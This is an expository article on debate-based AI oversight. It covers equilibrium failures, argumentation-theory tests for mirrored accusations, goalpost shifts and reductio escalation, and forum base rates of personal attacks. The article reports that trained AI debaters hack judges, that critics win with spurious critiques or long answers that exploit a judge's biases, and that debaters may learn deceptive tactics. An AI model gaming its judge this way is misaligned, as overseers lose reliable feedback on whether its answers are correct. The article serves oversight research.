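# When adversarial argument stops informing the judge, and what this means for AI oversight by debate

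## What debate-based oversight is and when its verdicts stop carrying information

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work their supervisors cannot check. Two AI systems argue opposing sides of a question before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model. The judge's verdict determines which system earns a reward, and developers can train the systems on that reward. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the study of how to give accurate feedback to a system that knows more, or reasons better, than whoever gives the feedback.

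Developers usually train a language model by having people, or another model, rate its answers. This works while the rater can tell a good answer from a bad one. Past that point, the rater rewards whatever looks good. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes this difficulty in stages. A person can demonstrate some tasks. A person cannot perform others, such as a backflip by an oddly shaped robot, but can recognise when they are done well. On the hardest tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to see unless somebody points it out. That objection may also be wrong, and then somebody has to point out the mistake in it.

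In a debate, this exchange continues until it reaches a point the judge can settle. "AI Safety via Debate" compares this to the board game Go. A novice cannot tell whether a champion's move is good, but can watch two champions finish the game and count the score at the end.

### The 2018 game

The original game has five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
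3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. Each debater's reward depends on winning, and the game is zero-sum: whatever one debater gains, the other loses.

Irving and colleagues illustrated debate with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind. Alice may not switch to Hawaii halfway through, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska and a debater who switches has lost.

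The debaters follow one line of objections and replies through a very large tree of possible arguments, rather than listing everything relevant to the choice. If both play well, that single line is evidence about the whole tree. Counting prime numbers shows how much work this can save. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below a million, and how many lie in each half of the range. The judge checks that the two halves add up to the total, so if the total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong too. Bob points to a wrong half, Alice splits it the same way, and after about twenty splits they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test for primality. In complexity theory, a judge limited to polynomial time (running time that grows as a fixed power of the question's length) can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial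 amount of memory, provided both debaters play perfectly. Irving and colleagues offered this as an analogy, since no real model plays perfectly and no human judge is an algorithm.

"AI safety via debate" depends on its central claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The claim clearly holds in the prime number example, as long as Bob can count primes. The paper acknowledges that whether it holds for arguments in ordinary language is an empirical question. If it does, the hope is that training will settle on both debaters being honest, and that self-play will find this outcome. In self-play, copies of one model play both sides and learn from who wins, which is how AlphaZero learned Go. Both debaters choose their own answers, so neither has to defend a falsehood, as a lawyer or a school debater might.

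In the small 2018 experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest side won on 88.9% of the images. That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and could adapt the lie during the game. The result is encouraging only in a narrow sense, because the liar could pick misleading pixels but could not invent any, so the experiment had no equivalent of a false accusation. A version with human players came closer to allowing one, since they described a hidden photograph of a cat or a dog and could say anything they liked. OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the announcement for general readers, reports that the honest player tended to win this version, but only in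 informal play.

### Training with debate and judging with its help

In the original proposal, developers use debate only to train the model. Afterwards, they ask it a question and stop after step 2, when it gives its answer. Researchers also use debate without training a model, to help a judge who needs a verdict now. Success means something different in each of these uses.

For a judge who needs help, debate is useful if it makes the verdicts more accurate. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an answer and nobody opposes it. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked non-experts about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after they read an exchange. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate and showed no real change with consultancy,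 going from 51.3% to 48.8%. Results for AI judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance.

When debate is used for training, the goal is to improve the model's own answers. Recent training experiments often split the debaters into a proposer, which answers the question, and a critic, which attacks or assesses the answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained one Google model in both roles on competition-style mathematics, with a smaller, fixed model as the judge. They sampled the judge eight times per exchange. If a fraction r of the votes went to the proposer, the critic's reward was 1 − r. The proposer's accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a model trained against the same judge without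 a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers.

The gain in peak accuracy is modest, and the critic's effect later in training matters more. Without a critic, accuracy declined as training went on while the judge's approval kept rising. This is judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting the judge's errors instead of by being right. Kenton and colleagues tracked it with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how well verdicts match the truth on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. The judge's MCC fell steadily without a critic and held up for much longer with one.

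The two measures can diverge. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, also from 2026, in which the proposer's accuracy rose even as the critic learned to win with spurious critiques, objections that persuade whether or not the fault exists. For example, if half of a proposer's answers are correct, and the critic persuades the judge to accept only 10% of the correct ones and 1% of the wrong ones, the verdicts are right 54.5% of the time, hardly better than a coin flip. Yet a correct answer still earns ten times as much reward, on average, as a wrong one, so the proposer still has an incentive to be right. The difference between the two acceptance rates, here nine percentage points, is the reward gap.

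How much dishonesty we can tolerate from the critic therefore depends on what the debate is used for. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an informal account of a DeepMind experiment, Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, because they keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest. They want the critic to behave like a highly motivated defence attorney. But in preliminary runs with no cap on the length of the critic's responses, the critic hacked the judge and the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Someone who acts on the verdict can tolerate much less dishonesty. The same is true of anyone who uses verdicts to measure a training run, as *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) does.

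### Equilibria that tell the judge nothing

An equilibrium is a pair of strategies where neither debater can do better by changing only their own. If training pushes debaters towards anything stable, it pushes them towards an equilibrium, so we need to know how they would argue there. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for any protocol used to support a safety argument. Honesty must be the best strategy for both debaters at equilibrium, and debaters with realistic computing power must be able to reach that equilibrium.

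The definition of equilibrium does not guarantee honesty. Suppose two debaters, one of whom is right, can each either lay out evidence or accuse the other of deceit, and an unanswered accusation impresses the judge more than it should. The table gives invented figures for how often the debater who is right wins.

| | Wrong side gives evidence | Wrong side accuses |
|---|---|---|
| Right side gives evidence | 90% | 40% |
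| Right side accuses | 95% | 50% |

If both sides give evidence, the judge picks the right side 90% of the time. The wrong side can raise its chance of winning from 10% to 60% by switching to accusation. The right side then wins 40% of the time with evidence alone and 50% with a counter-accusation, so it accuses too. Neither side switches back, because either would win less often with evidence alone. One accusation is true and the other false, but they read much the same, so the judge does no better than a coin toss. This is a degenerate equilibrium, meaning one in which the judge learns little or nothing from the exchange about which side is right.

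More training will not help here, because the game has no other equilibrium with this judge. Fixing the problem requires either a judge who discounts unsupported accusations or rules that penalize them.

A judge who learns can fail in a different way, by ignoring the persuader. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) studied a game between one persuader, the prover, and a judge who trains alongside it, the verifier. They showed that a verifier who ignores the prover altogether can be part of an equilibrium. The prover then has no reason to send useful messages, so the verifier has no reason to start listening. A better equilibrium exists, but neither player can reach it alone. They also found that in one arrangement where the prover commits to its strategy first, it does best by revealing nothing about the right answer. They called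 this "flood-the-zone", after the disinformation tactic. These results concern one prover, so they do not carry over directly to two debaters before a frozen judge. They fit a human judge better, since a person may well stop reading critics after fifty of them have alleged fraud.

Debates can also be uninformative without having reached an equilibrium. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report that the debaters they trained "collapse into non-informative equilibria". But their models were small, with one to eight billion parameters, and their own measurements show that the main debater barely changed during training. The exchanges were poor because the models had hardly learned to debate, so the result is little evidence of where stronger debaters would end up.

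### Three failures that look alike

A run of bad verdicts can have at least three causes, and they call for different repairs.

The exchange may carry no information, as in the bottom right corner of the table. In that case, even the most careful reader could do no better from the transcript alone, and replacing the judge helps only if the new judge changes what the debaters find worth saying.

The judge may also misread an informative exchange. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's speeches to exploit a bias, for instance by adding jargon, padding or fallacies. They didn't change the story's evidence, so the judges still had the facts needed to settle the case. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage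 points towards the rewritten side, whether it was accusing the culprit or an innocent suspect. The size of this effect should be treated with some caution, because the researchers kept only rewrites that had already swayed at least one AI judge.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports AI judges misreading critics on programming and logic problems. Debate improved the judge's labels in three of five pairings of debater and judge. In the other two, the judge checked far less once a critic had spoken, and summarised the critic's disagreement as testimony instead of verifying it. In both pairings, the critic was also no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. Five pairings are too few to show whether the critic's weakness or the judge's reduced checking mattered more.

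Finally, the judge may favour one role. When Kenton and colleagues put no word limit on critiques, the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost all problems, because the judge preferred long answers. Elasky and colleagues found a bias in the other direction: consultancy made judges agree with the proposer more often whether or not the proposer was right, even though the proposer had chosen which answer to defend. Irving and colleagues had expected speaking order to give some advantage, and suggested simultaneous statements or a second debate with the order reversed. A bias towards one role does not by itself make the verdict uninformative, as the judge who accepted a tenth of the correct answers shows. But if the critic wins every time, the verdict carries no information, however good the arguments are, because it is the same for right and wrong answers.

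### Three patterns of argument

People who argue to win often fall into habits that seem likely to produce these failures. In a mirrored accusation, each side answers a charge with the same or an equivalent charge, such as answering "you invented that step" with "you invented that objection". In a goalpost shift, a debater changes the claim it defends after the other side refutes it, or the standard of proof it demands after the other side meets it. In reductio escalation, each side draws increasingly extreme consequences from the other's position without showing that they follow. AI systems can behave in similar ways. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) describes language models that turned aggressive under competitive pressure, which it calls over-competition.

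Each pattern works against something the 2018 game needs. Irving and colleagues wanted the judge's opinion to settle by the last statement, but debaters who answer every charge with a counter-charge can keep it changing. They also wanted a debater who abandons an answer to lose, and a debater who shifts the goalposts is trying to avoid that loss. A good debate narrows towards a claim small enough to check, but reductio escalation broadens it to claims that neither the judge nor the debaters can check. These patterns don't prove that the verdict fails, since a judge might see through all three, or a proposer might keep improving while the critic rants. Anyone who designs or audits such a protocol needs to find out whether the verdict still depends on who is right once the debaters argue this way, and whether a proposer that trains on it still learns to give correct answers.

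## Telling mirrored accusations, goalpost shifts and reductio escalation from sound argument

Each of these patterns can also appear in sound argument. When a critic and a proposer accuse each other of inventing a quotation, either or both may be right. A debater may change a claim because the evidence requires it. Drawing an absurd consequence from an opponent's position is one of the oldest ways to refute it. A coder (someone who labels the moves in a transcript) who goes by wording alone will therefore condemn good debaters along with bad ones. Argumentation theory, the study of how people argue and how they should, offers better tests.

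### How an argument turns into a quarrel

In *Informal Logic*, the philosopher Douglas Walton distinguishes six types of dialogue by their purpose. In a persuasion dialogue, two people disagree and each tries to prove a thesis from premises the other accepts. People hold an inquiry to establish a fact, a negotiation to reach a deal, a deliberation to choose a course of action, and an information-seeking dialogue to learn what somebody else knows. In the sixth type, eristic dialogue (from the Greek for a fight), each side tries only to defeat the other.

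The best-known kind of eristic dialogue is the quarrel, in which both parties attack each other by any means available, usually personal attacks. Krabbe and van Laar (2007), in *About Old and New Dialectic*, add that people who quarrel trade blame while pretending to give reasons, which is useful to know when reading transcripts. They also describe a calmer variety, the eristic discussion, in which participants compete to build the more devastating argument, whether or not it is sound. This is probably the closer comparison for AI debaters, since a system trained to win can learn that tricks work without being angry.

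A debate before a judge falls between persuasion and a quarrel. Walton ranks it above a quarrel because the judge is not the target of the attacks and rules can forbid the worst of them. But the debaters are trying to impress the judge, so fallacies and personal attacks are good tactics whenever they work.

Walton calls a change from one type of dialogue to another a dialectical shift. *Types of Dialogue, Dialectical Relevance and Textual Congruity* (Walton and Macagno, 2007) gives the example of a homeowner and a builder haggling over the depth of a house's foundations. The builder proposes two feet and says it is the owner's turn to concede. The owner asks what the government specifies for that soil. This shifts the dialogue from negotiation to information-seeking, and the shift is licit because the answer will help them finish the negotiation. If they had started blaming each other for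 the delay, the shift would have made a deal harder to reach.

Walton and Macagno use a profile of dialogue to check individual moves. The reader takes a short run of moves, identifies the question the last move had to answer, lists the replies that would have answered it, and compares the actual reply with that list. If a critic asks where a figure comes from, the proposer can answer by citing a source, withdrawing the figure or explaining why the source doesn't matter, but not by calling the critic a liar.

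Van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2007), in *The Contextuality of Fallacies*, object that Walton's dialogue types mix descriptions of how people talk with norms for how they ought to. They also ask what the idea of a shift between types adds. If threats are normal in a negotiation but fallacious in a persuasion dialogue, it seems enough to say that the threat was out of place in the dialogue the parties were having. Worse, anyone caught in a fallacy can use the idea as an excuse by claiming to have been proposing a different kind of dialogue.

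Their own theory, pragma-dialectics, judges every argument by the rules of a critical discussion, an ideal exchange in which the parties resolve a disagreement by testing each other's standpoints. Real arguers want to win as well as to be reasonable, and van Eemeren and Houtlosser call trying to do both strategic manoeuvring. The manoeuvring derails, and becomes a fallacy, when the wish to win leads an arguer to break a rule. Fallacies are hard to spot because arguers still appear to follow the rules and listeners assume that they do. *The pragma-dialectical approach to the fallacies revisited* (2023) reports that ordinary arguers accept these rules too. This is mildly encouraging for anyone planning to use human coders, although coders who agree on a rule may still disagree about who broke it.

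Pragma-dialectics is the better tool for labelling a single move. The purpose of an oversight debate is fixed in advance as helping the judge find out who is right, so a coder needn't work out which type of dialogue the debaters think they are in. Walton's idea is more useful for the transcript as a whole, because an exchange can become a quarrel over several turns even if no single turn is outrageous.

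### Commitments and the burden of proof

Both theories need a record of what each side has claimed. Macagno (2008), in *Dialectical Relevance and Dialogical Context in Walton's Pragmatic Theory*, describes the commitment store, which Charles Hamblin introduced in 1970 for this purpose. Each participant has a store that lists the statements they have gone on record as accepting. They must defend these commitments when challenged, and can withdraw them only under certain conditions. A store may contain contradictions, but the other side can challenge them.

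Some commitments enter the store without anyone stating them. Anyone who answers yes or no to "Have you stopped abusing your spouse?" admits to past abuse. A debater who asks why the other side hid a file uses the same trick, since any direct answer concedes that there was a file and someone hid it. In Walton's version of the system, the answerer can deny the hidden claim, and the questioner then has to support it. A coder should likewise enter the claim in the questioner's store.

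The burden of proof, the duty to support a claim, starts with whoever makes the claim but can shift to the listener. Castro Amenábar (2022), in *Argumentation and disagreement*, gives the example of someone who says it will rain tomorrow because the weather forecaster said so. That creates a presumption of rain, and a listener who disagrees now needs a reason. A fallacy can create an unwarranted presumption because it resembles a good argument. The listener then has what Castro Amenábar calls the burden of the fallacy, which means the presumption stands unless they show what is wrong with the argument.

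This makes a bad argument much easier to produce than to answer. But a debater who calls something a fallacy or a fabrication is also making a claim, and should give the judge support for it.

### Mirrored accusations

A tu quoque, Latin for "you too", is a reply that turns a charge back on the accuser. Textbooks treat it as a fallacy, because the accuser's faults don't make the charge false. If a father tells his son that smoking is unhealthy, and the son points out that his father smokes, smoking is still unhealthy. Lumer (2011), in *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, sums up the traditional view that the reply is a legitimate request for the other side to make its position coherent, but not a good argument.

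Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, argues that the reply can still be relevant. If the son was relying on his father's word, the father's smoking is some reason to doubt his sincerity or competence. Hypocrisy can also be evidence that the advice is impractical. Aikin sets three conditions, each with an example of a charge that fails it:

- The circumstances must be similar. A parent who goes to bed later than a small child is not applying a double standard, because adults need less sleep.
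- The behaviour must be regular. A vegetarian who once gave in to a plate of ribs can still sincerely believe that eating meat is wrong.
- The behaviour must be recent. An atheist who was an altar boy 30 years ago has probably just changed his mind.

In an AI debate, a counter-charge matters to the extent that the judge has to take a debater's word for something. Suppose a critic says that the proposer misquoted a document the judge can't see. If the proposer shows that three of the critic's four quotations were false, the judge has a reason to doubt the charge. If the judge can open the document, the critic's record hardly matters, because the judge can check the quotation directly.

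Charges of self-contradiction need a further check. In *More about Fallacies as Derailments of Strategic Maneuvering*, van Eemeren and Houtlosser (2003) hold an inconsistency against a party only if both statements belong to the same discussion, meaning that the disagreement, the rules, the other starting points and the party's role are all unchanged. The condition about roles matters for self-play because a model trained that way will often have defended the opposite answer in the previous debate, which is no evidence of bad faith.

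Van Eemeren and Houtlosser cite a 1999 decision in which the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to apply tu quoque, the argument that the other side did the same, to international humanitarian law, because obligations under that law don't depend on the other side keeping them. The judges would still admit some evidence about events outside the indictment, for example to rebut an allegation, but the defence had to state the purpose of that evidence first. A coder can similarly ask which allegation a counter-charge rebuts.

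A mirrored accusation often gives the judge no evidence about the original one. Bowell (2023), in *Whataboutisms*, describes "what about...?" replies as a way to redirect attention from the case at hand. Casey and Aikin (2024), in *What About Whataboutism?*, are more sympathetic, because such a reply can point out something relevant that the discussion has ignored. But it leaves the original point unanswered. They also describe bothsiderism, the error onlookers make when they decide that nobody can settle a question merely because people still disagree about it. A judge makes this error by concluding that the truth is out of reach because two debaters call each other liars.

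An accusation without evidence can still be informative if debaters make it more often when it is true. Suppose critics allege fabrication in 90% of the debates where the proposer fabricated something, and in 80% of those where it didn't. A judge who initially put the probability of fabrication at 50% should raise it only to 53% on hearing the accusation, because 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) is about 0.53. If proposers always respond by accusing the critic of the same thing, that response shouldn't change the judge's estimate at all. An accusation the judge can check, such as one that gives the number of the line where the quotation should appear, can change the estimate much more.

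### Goalpost shifts

A coder who marked every change of position as a fault would reward stubbornness. Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, points out that retractions can disrupt a discussion when they come too often or at critical moments. But resolving a dispute requires a retraction, because someone has to give up either the claim or the doubt about it.

Castro Amenábar gives an example of revising a claim well. A biologist tells a colloquium that a drug doesn't cause a certain side effect, because a study of 30 people found no cases. A colleague objects that the study shows only that the effect is unlikely. The biologist agrees and publicly withdraws the stronger claim. (Even "unlikely" is a little too strong, since finding no cases among 30 people is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.) The same change would have been a goalpost shift if the biologist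 had insisted that "unlikely" was the claim all along.

Debaters can also shift the standard of proof they demand from the other side. Snopes, the fact-checking site, quotes the philosopher Dave Hahn on conspiracy theorists who name the evidence that would change their minds. They move the goalposts if someone produces that evidence and they ask for more. Asking for more is reasonable when the evidence produced is flawed. If a critic asks for a source and the proposer cites an advertisement, the critic can fairly ask for a better one.

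A critic can have much the same effect by endlessly asking new questions. The Non Sequitur's blog post *Enlarging the goalposts* compares this to enlarging the playing field until nobody can catch the other player. In an example from Casey and Aikin, one person suggests buying a dishwasher, and the other asks fair questions about the cost and the heat. The second person then asks about the noise, the water, the electricity, the residue on the glasses and the risk of breakdowns, until the number of questions makes a decent case look weak. The warning sign in a transcript is a critic who moves on to the next question without saying whether the last answer was good enough.

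### Reductio escalation

*Problems with reductio proofs* (Dutilh Novaes, 2015) follows the ancient commentator Proclus in dividing a reductio ad absurdum into three parts: assume a claim, derive an absurdity from it, and conclude that the claim is false. The method may descend from the one Socrates uses in Plato's dialogues, as *Dialectical refutations and reductio ad absurdum* (Dutilh Novaes, 2015) argues. Socrates asks questions until his partner has made several commitments, then shows that they can't all be true, so he is refuting something his partner has actually said.

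A critic can validly derive a contradiction and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Suppose a proposer says there are 25 prime numbers below 100, with 16 of them below 50 and 10 above. Since 16 and 10 make 26, at least one of the three figures is wrong. A critic who concludes that the total is wrong is mistaken, because the total is right and there are only 15 primes below 50. Dutilh Novaes calls this the culprit problem. A contradiction shows that the assumptions can't all be true, but it doesn't show which one to give up.

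Debaters also confuse a reductio with an argument from consequences. In *Refuting a Standpoint by Appealing to Its Outcomes*, Jansen distinguishes a reductio, which depends on what a claim logically implies, from an argument from consequences, which depends on what the claim would cause. Walton and Macagno give an example from the Mexican War of the 1840s, in which a speaker says that questioning the justice of the American cause would comfort the country's enemies. That may be a reason to keep quiet, but it has no bearing on whether the war was just. Arguments from consequences are reasonable when the question is what to do, but irrelevant when the judge has to decide what is true.

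In reductio escalation, a debater skips the steps between what an opponent said and the extreme position the debater attributes to them. Castro Amenábar discusses an exchange in the House of Commons in November 1990, in which Simon Hughes said that the gap between the richest and poorest tenths of the population had widened under Margaret Thatcher. She replied that he would rather the poor were poorer, provided the rich were less rich. Her reply assumes that anyone who objects to a wider gap would accept more poverty to narrow it, which Hughes had not said. Thatcher's supporters cheered, and Castro Amenábar doubts that any correction could have undone the effect.

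To tell an unsound reductio from a sound one, the coder should look for a missing premise. In a sound reductio, the debater states every added premise, and either the opponent accepts it or the judge can check it. When a debater leaves a premise out, the coder should write it in and ask whether the opponent would accept it.

### Five ways to answer an unsound move

How debaters respond to these tactics affects what the judge sees next. Castro Amenábar compares five responses from the literature, using an invented television debate between two senators, Anna and Jake. Jake argues that some illegal immigrants should be able to regularise their status. Anna says he only thinks so because his family's company employs many of them.

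1. Jake can ignore the attack and go on with his argument. This may calm things down, but the charge stands and Anna learns that attacks cost nothing.
2. He can end the discussion. That penalises an uncooperative opponent, but leaves the question open, which helps whoever prefers the status quo.
3. He can start a metadialogue, a discussion about the discussion, by pointing out that Anna has attacked him instead of his argument. If he proves it, he removes the fallacy. But he has to prove it, and the two of them may never get back to immigration.
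4. He can try to re-rail the discussion by asking how his family's business affects his argument. Anna can then restate the attack as a claim about bias, which he can answer, or she can refuse.
5. He can use a counter-fallacy, such as replying that Anna always attacks people and isn't a serious arguer. This may offset the impression she made and discourage her from doing it again, but it may also provoke another attack. Castro Amenábar rejects the version in which Jake calls her a fascist, because it starts a new dispute and contributes nothing to the old one.

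Castro Amenábar suggests choosing a response to a fallacy by how adversarial the exchange is and how much the right answer matters. When people are cooperating, the guide recommends a metadialogue if the answer matters and ignoring the fallacy if it doesn't. When the exchange is hostile, it recommends a counter-fallacy if the answer matters and ending the discussion if little depends on it. Re-railing suits cases in the middle.

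The guide prefers a counter-fallacy to a metadialogue mainly because a hostile opponent will probably never admit the fault. Oversight debates are hostile by design, so taken at face value, the guide recommends counter-fallacies there too, even though they start mirrored accusations and the debate exists to find the right answer. But the opponent's admission matters less in front of a judge, who can see the fault without it. A debater can help the judge by showing where the fault lies or asking for a version of the charge that the judge can check. The guide also relies on invented and historical examples rather than experiments, so it provides no evidence that counter-fallacies help a judge decide correctly.

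### Coding a transcript

These ideas suggest a procedure for coding a debate:

1. Keep a list of each debater's commitments, including the hidden ones, and cross off any that the debater withdraws.
2. For each turn, write down the question it had to answer.
3. Label the move, using the table below where it resembles one of the three patterns.
4. Record what the turn gives a careful judge that earlier turns did not. This could be evidence, a step of reasoning, a relevant possibility or a withdrawn claim.

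| Pattern | Sound form | Unsound form | Questions to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirrored accusation | A supported counter-charge that rebuts the original charge, or bears on something the judge must take on trust | A counter-charge that leaves the original charge unanswered | Which allegation does it rebut? Can the judge check it? Are the two cases similar, and from the same discussion? |
| Goalpost shift | An open correction, or a new demand that identifies a fault in the last answer | A silent change of claim, or a higher standard with no reason given | What did the debater claim or demand before? Had the other side refuted or met it? Does the debater admit the change? |
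| Reductio escalation | A derivation from something the opponent has said, with every premise stated | An extreme consequence with steps missing, or one that is only unpleasant | Did the opponent say it? Which premises are missing? Is the result impossible, or merely bad? Could another premise be the culprit? |

It is worth having two people code each transcript separately, because some moves are close calls.

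In an invented debate, the proposer says a company's bid for a contract arrived before the 17:00 deadline, and the critic says it was late. The proposer is right and quotes the website's log accurately. The judge can open any line of the log that a debater cites.

| Turn | Debater | Argument | Label | What is new for the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proposer | Line 412 of the log records the bid at 16:43. | Claim with evidence | A line to check |
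| 2 | Critic | The log is in UTC, an hour behind local time, so the bid arrived at 17:43. | Relevant objection, not yet supported | A possibility that would reverse the answer |
| 3 | Proposer | Line 3 of the log states that all times are local. | Reply with evidence | A line that answers the objection |
| 4 | Critic | A line like that proves nothing. The proposer must prove that the clock was accurate that day. | Goalpost shift | Nothing |
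| 5 | Proposer | The critic made up the UTC setting to deceive the judge. | Accusation, partly supported by line 3 | Nothing about when the bid arrived |
| 6 | Critic | The proposer made up line 3 to deceive the judge. | Mirrored accusation | Nothing, since the judge could already open line 3 |
| 7 | Proposer | If line 3 proves nothing, no record can be trusted and every contract is void. | Reductio escalation | Nothing |
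| 8 | Critic | If we believe line 3, any fraudster can rewrite any record and no public money is safe. | Reductio escalation in return | Nothing |

The exchange stopped being informative after turn 3. A judge who has opened lines 3 and 412 by then has as much reason to accept the proposer's answer as one who reads to the end. The proposer was right but still wrote two of the five uninformative turns, so a coder who expects the honest side to argue well will mislabel some moves.

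Turn 4 is the borderline case, because clocks can be wrong. But the bid would be late only if this clock was at least 17 minutes slow, and the critic gives no reason to think it was. If the critic had withdrawn the UTC objection and cited an entry showing that an engineer set the clock forward 20 minutes the next morning, the same demand would have been a sound and strong new objection.

The proposer also missed a sound reductio at turn 7 that would have given the judge something new to check, however the critic replied. Suppose that, under the competition rules, the website closes automatically at 17:00. If the log were in UTC, the website would have accepted this bid 43 minutes after closing. The critic could still blame the closing mechanism instead of the time zone, but would then need evidence that the mechanism had failed.

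Turn 6 is the riskiest move for the critic because the judge can expose it by opening one line. A judge who doesn't open that line has only the conflicting claims of the critic and the proposer to go on.

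## How often people and untrained models argue this way

A mirrored accusation in an AI debater's transcript may come from the human writing the model learned from rather than from debate training, since people trade accusations too. To tell whether debate training has changed a model, an auditor needs a base rate, meaning how often people, or models with no debate training, argue the same way. Researchers have counted personal attacks in some detail, but none of the studies below counts goalpost shifts or reductio escalation.

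### Personal attacks on debating forums

Change My View is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters who change their minds award the successful challenger a point called a delta, and moderators delete rude or hostile comments. *Before Name-calling* (Habernal, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) studied a complete copy of the forum, including the deleted comments. Moderators had labelled 3,866 of about 2 million posts, or 0.2%, as personal attacks.

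The researchers asked crowd workers to label several hundred comments, about half of which the moderators had called attacks. The workers agreed with the moderators on 87.8% of the comments, and a closer look at the disagreements revealed 11 attacks that the moderators had missed. So the true rate is above 0.2%, possibly well above. If the moderators missed one attack in every 500 of the remaining posts, the true rate would be about 0.4%.

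An AI debater is more likely to allege fabrication than to swear, so the kind of attack matters. Workers marked the words that made 400 of these comments attacks. Nearly a third of the marked phrases were vulgar insults, 13% were jibes about literacy, such as "Reading comprehension is your friend", and about 8% were accusations of lying, trolling or arguing fallaciously. The 0.2% figure excludes polite accusations, such as a claim that an opponent misquoted a source, because they break no rule. It measures rudeness, which only partly overlaps with the unsupported accusations a coder would look for in a debate.

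Habernal and colleagues report that people answered an attack with another attack in only 15% of cases, though that is about 75 times the forum's overall rate of attacks. Some of the difference must come from heated topics that provoke both sides. Among threads with a single attack, 48.6% ended with it. The researchers connect this with the popular belief that people turn to insults when they run out of arguments. Moderators may also have ended some of these threads by deleting the attack before anyone could reply.

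About two-thirds of the people who made these attacks had written nothing earlier in the thread, and only a fifth of the threads with attacks were exchanges between the original poster and one other person. Those two-person exchanges are the closest comparison to an oversight debate, which has no outside commenters.

The rate also varies widely between forums. In *Dummy Grandpa, do you know anything?*, Patel, Mukherjee and Mondal (2022) trained a classifier on the Change My View labels and ran it on 265,000 comments from CreateDebate, a site where only the person who starts a debate can moderate it. The classifier labelled 31% of the comments as personal attacks, and its labels matched a manual check 94% of the time. More than half of the comments from a group of highly active users were attacks. Stricter moderation on Change My View probably explains part of the gap between 0.2% and 31%,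 but the two sites also attract different people, and a classifier flags comments that moderators wouldn't remove.

### What comes before an attack

Habernal and colleagues also looked at what people wrote just before an attack. They trained a neural network to read three consecutive comments from a two-person exchange and predict whether the next step would be an attack or a delta. It was right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then read the comments and noted which phrases the network had weighted most heavily.

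Many of these phrases were about the argument itself. People accused each other of committing fallacies, offering no evidence or not having read the last comment, and they told their opponents what they "obviously" thought. They also used sarcasm, gave orders and swore for emphasis.

Castro Amenábar recommends pointing out an opponent's fallacy as a form of metadialogue in cooperative exchanges, but this finding suggests that it can go badly. The evidence is weak because the network only had to separate threads that ended in an attack from threads where somebody was persuaded. The same phrases may be common in any argument where nobody is being persuaded, including the many that stay polite.

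Controversial topics are a poor predictor of attacks. Crowd workers rated 1,800 opening posts for controversy on a scale from 1 (not really controversial) to 3 (very controversial). Posts that drew attacks but no deltas averaged 1.23, and posts that drew deltas but no attacks averaged 1.06. The difference is statistically clear but small, and both averages are near the bottom of the scale. The exceptions were a few posts on subjects such as religion, gender, race and American politics, which drew more than 50 attacks each. Choosing uncontroversial questions for an AI debate is therefore unlikely to prevent accusations by itself.

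Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations Gone Awry*, looked for earlier warning signs on Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss changes to articles. They collected 1,270 conversations in matched pairs. Both conversations in a pair came from the same talk page and began politely, but one later included a personal attack by one of its first two speakers.

Conversations that turned hostile more often opened with a direct question or a sentence beginning "you", while those that stayed civil more often opened with a greeting, thanks or a hedge such as "I think". A simple statistical model picked the conversation that would turn hostile in 61.6% of pairs, based on politeness and the type of opening remark in the first comment and reply. Human volunteers picked correctly in 72%. The study shows only a correlation, and because its sample was designed so that half of the conversations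 turn hostile, it doesn't show how often this happens in general.

These warning signs would mislead someone auditing an AI debate. A good critic should ask direct questions, such as "Which line of the log shows this?" Politeness is also easy to produce, so a model could learn to thank its opponent before making a false accusation.

### What changes an opponent's mind

If hostile arguments seldom persuade anyone, people have some reason to avoid them. In *Winning Arguments*, Tan, Niculae and colleagues (2016) tested what persuades people on Change My View, using the deltas as a record of success. They matched each successful line of argument with an unsuccessful one that used similar words against the same post, giving 3,456 pairs.

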